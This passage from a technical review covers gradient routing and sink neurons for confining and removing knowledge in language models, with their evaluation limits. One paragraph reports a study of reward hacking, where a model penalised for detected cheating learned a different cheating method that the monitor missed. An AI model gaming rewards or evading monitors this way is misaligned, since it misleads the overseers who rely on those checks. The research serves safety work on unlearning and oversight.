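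Roland and colleagues tested this by removing half the labels from the training data of 400-million-parameter models. On unlabelled text, every module was active and every weight was trained. After ablation, the compute ratio on the forget subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Ablation did little harm on general text, where the ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. These ratios were measured before retraining, so they don't show how easily the models would regain the missing knowledge.

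In the forest story experiment, Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, in which separate blocks of neurons handle forget and retain data and only one block is active at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went through the retain block, so the forget block could not help predict them. Ablating the forget block made the model worse at forest stories only when every forest story was labelled. This lack of absorption fits the idea that forget units must help predict unlabelled data in order to absorb it.

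Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They gave their bilingual model unlabelled test stories and measured how large an update each group of weights would receive relative to its size. Spanish stories produced much larger updates in the forget weights than English stories did, as expected if absorption occurs. But the kept weights received updates of similar size from both languages, even though other experiments suggested they learned little Spanish. The researchers suspect the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

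Absorption also extends to related ideas, which is useful when labels are too narrow. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number in a model's shared channel, that number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". But a developer who routes virology may want to keep related fields such as immunology. If the virology units absorb some immunology in the same way, ablating them will remove that too.

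Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by cheating. They added two sets of neurons to already trained models. When a monitor detected cheating, only the set for unwanted behaviour learned from it. In six simple tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, ablating this set also suppressed forms of cheating that the monitor could not detect. With an eight-billion-parameter model, ablation reduced cheating almost to zero, whereas a model penalised for detected cheating learned another way to cheat and used it in about 26% of its attempts. Undetectable cheating never became common when the larger model trained with routing, so the simple tasks are better evidence of absorption.

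### Clean removal from heavily shared units

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) took a different approach that doesn't block gradients. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 neurons were active for every article, and each article also activated its own random 100 of 8,000 other neurons, which they call sinks.

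Every article updates the 500 shared neurons, and these updates interfere with one another. An article's sinks receive less interference, so they tend to store facts found only in that article, while the shared neurons store widely repeated facts. When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model largely lost the facts unique to the first article but kept the facts that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the first article.

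They also trained a model on general web text and the Harry Potter books. With the books' sinks turned off, the model relearned the books about as fast as a model that had never seen them. The post-hoc method NPO lost its effect within ten retraining steps.

Each sink neuron is active for about 1.25% of the articles, or roughly 75,000 of them. These neurons would probably score as almost completely mixed on a measure such as InfoM, with one factor for each article. The information about an article lies in a combination of neurons that hardly any other article shares, since two articles have only 1.25 sinks in common on average. Removal can therefore be precise in a trained network even when individual units score low, as it was in the small constructed networks.

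However, the tests switched sinks off without erasing their weights. Anyone who had the model's files and the rule for generating selections could switch them on again. To prevent this, a developer releasing the files would need to zero the article's sinks permanently, which would also remove a little of what the model learned from many other articles.

The three main papers on gradient routing (by Cloud and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues) judged their models by ablating and retraining them. None reports a disentanglement score, so their results cannot show whether a score would have predicted the outcome. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It applied SGTM during different shares of the training steps to produce models that separate biology from other subjects to different degrees. Specialising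 some of the weights on biology also made the representations of biology more disentangled from those of other subjects. Unlearning did more collateral damage in models with more entanglement. This result concerns whole subjects, so it leaves open whether the scores of individual units predict what ablating them will do.

### Limits of the evidence

Gradient routing cannot separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge. For example, Cloud and colleagues note that a cybersecurity researcher and a hacker need many of the same skills. They suggest a disposition may be easier to isolate, such as a tendency to use those skills for attacks. The reward-hacking results fit this suggestion because the models kept their ability to solve the tasks. But removing a disposition leaves the skills in the model, so someone could retrain it to use them harmfully again.

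Most of the evidence also concerns how well models predict text, not what they can do. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful results on WMDP, the question set on hazardous knowledge. They did check that the higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens, not just a few extreme ones. Even so, nobody knows how well a model with a compute ratio of 0.60 on virology text could answer a virologist's questions or plan an experiment.

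The largest pretrained model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Alex Cloud is an author of all three main papers and of the reward-hacking study, so the four are not fully independent evidence. Ghosal and colleagues provide separate support for confining knowledge during training, but they used a different method.

Ablation does not stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect their models to have it too.

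Developers normally train a language model further before release so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. Ward and colleagues showed that routing can work during such training, but they did not test whether a separation created earlier survives it. If a developer ablates the units before this training, the training may restore part of the capability through the units that remain. If the developer waits until afterward, the model may have learned to rely on the forget units for ordinary conversation. In either case, the developer would have to rerun the ablation and relearning tests on the model that users will receive.
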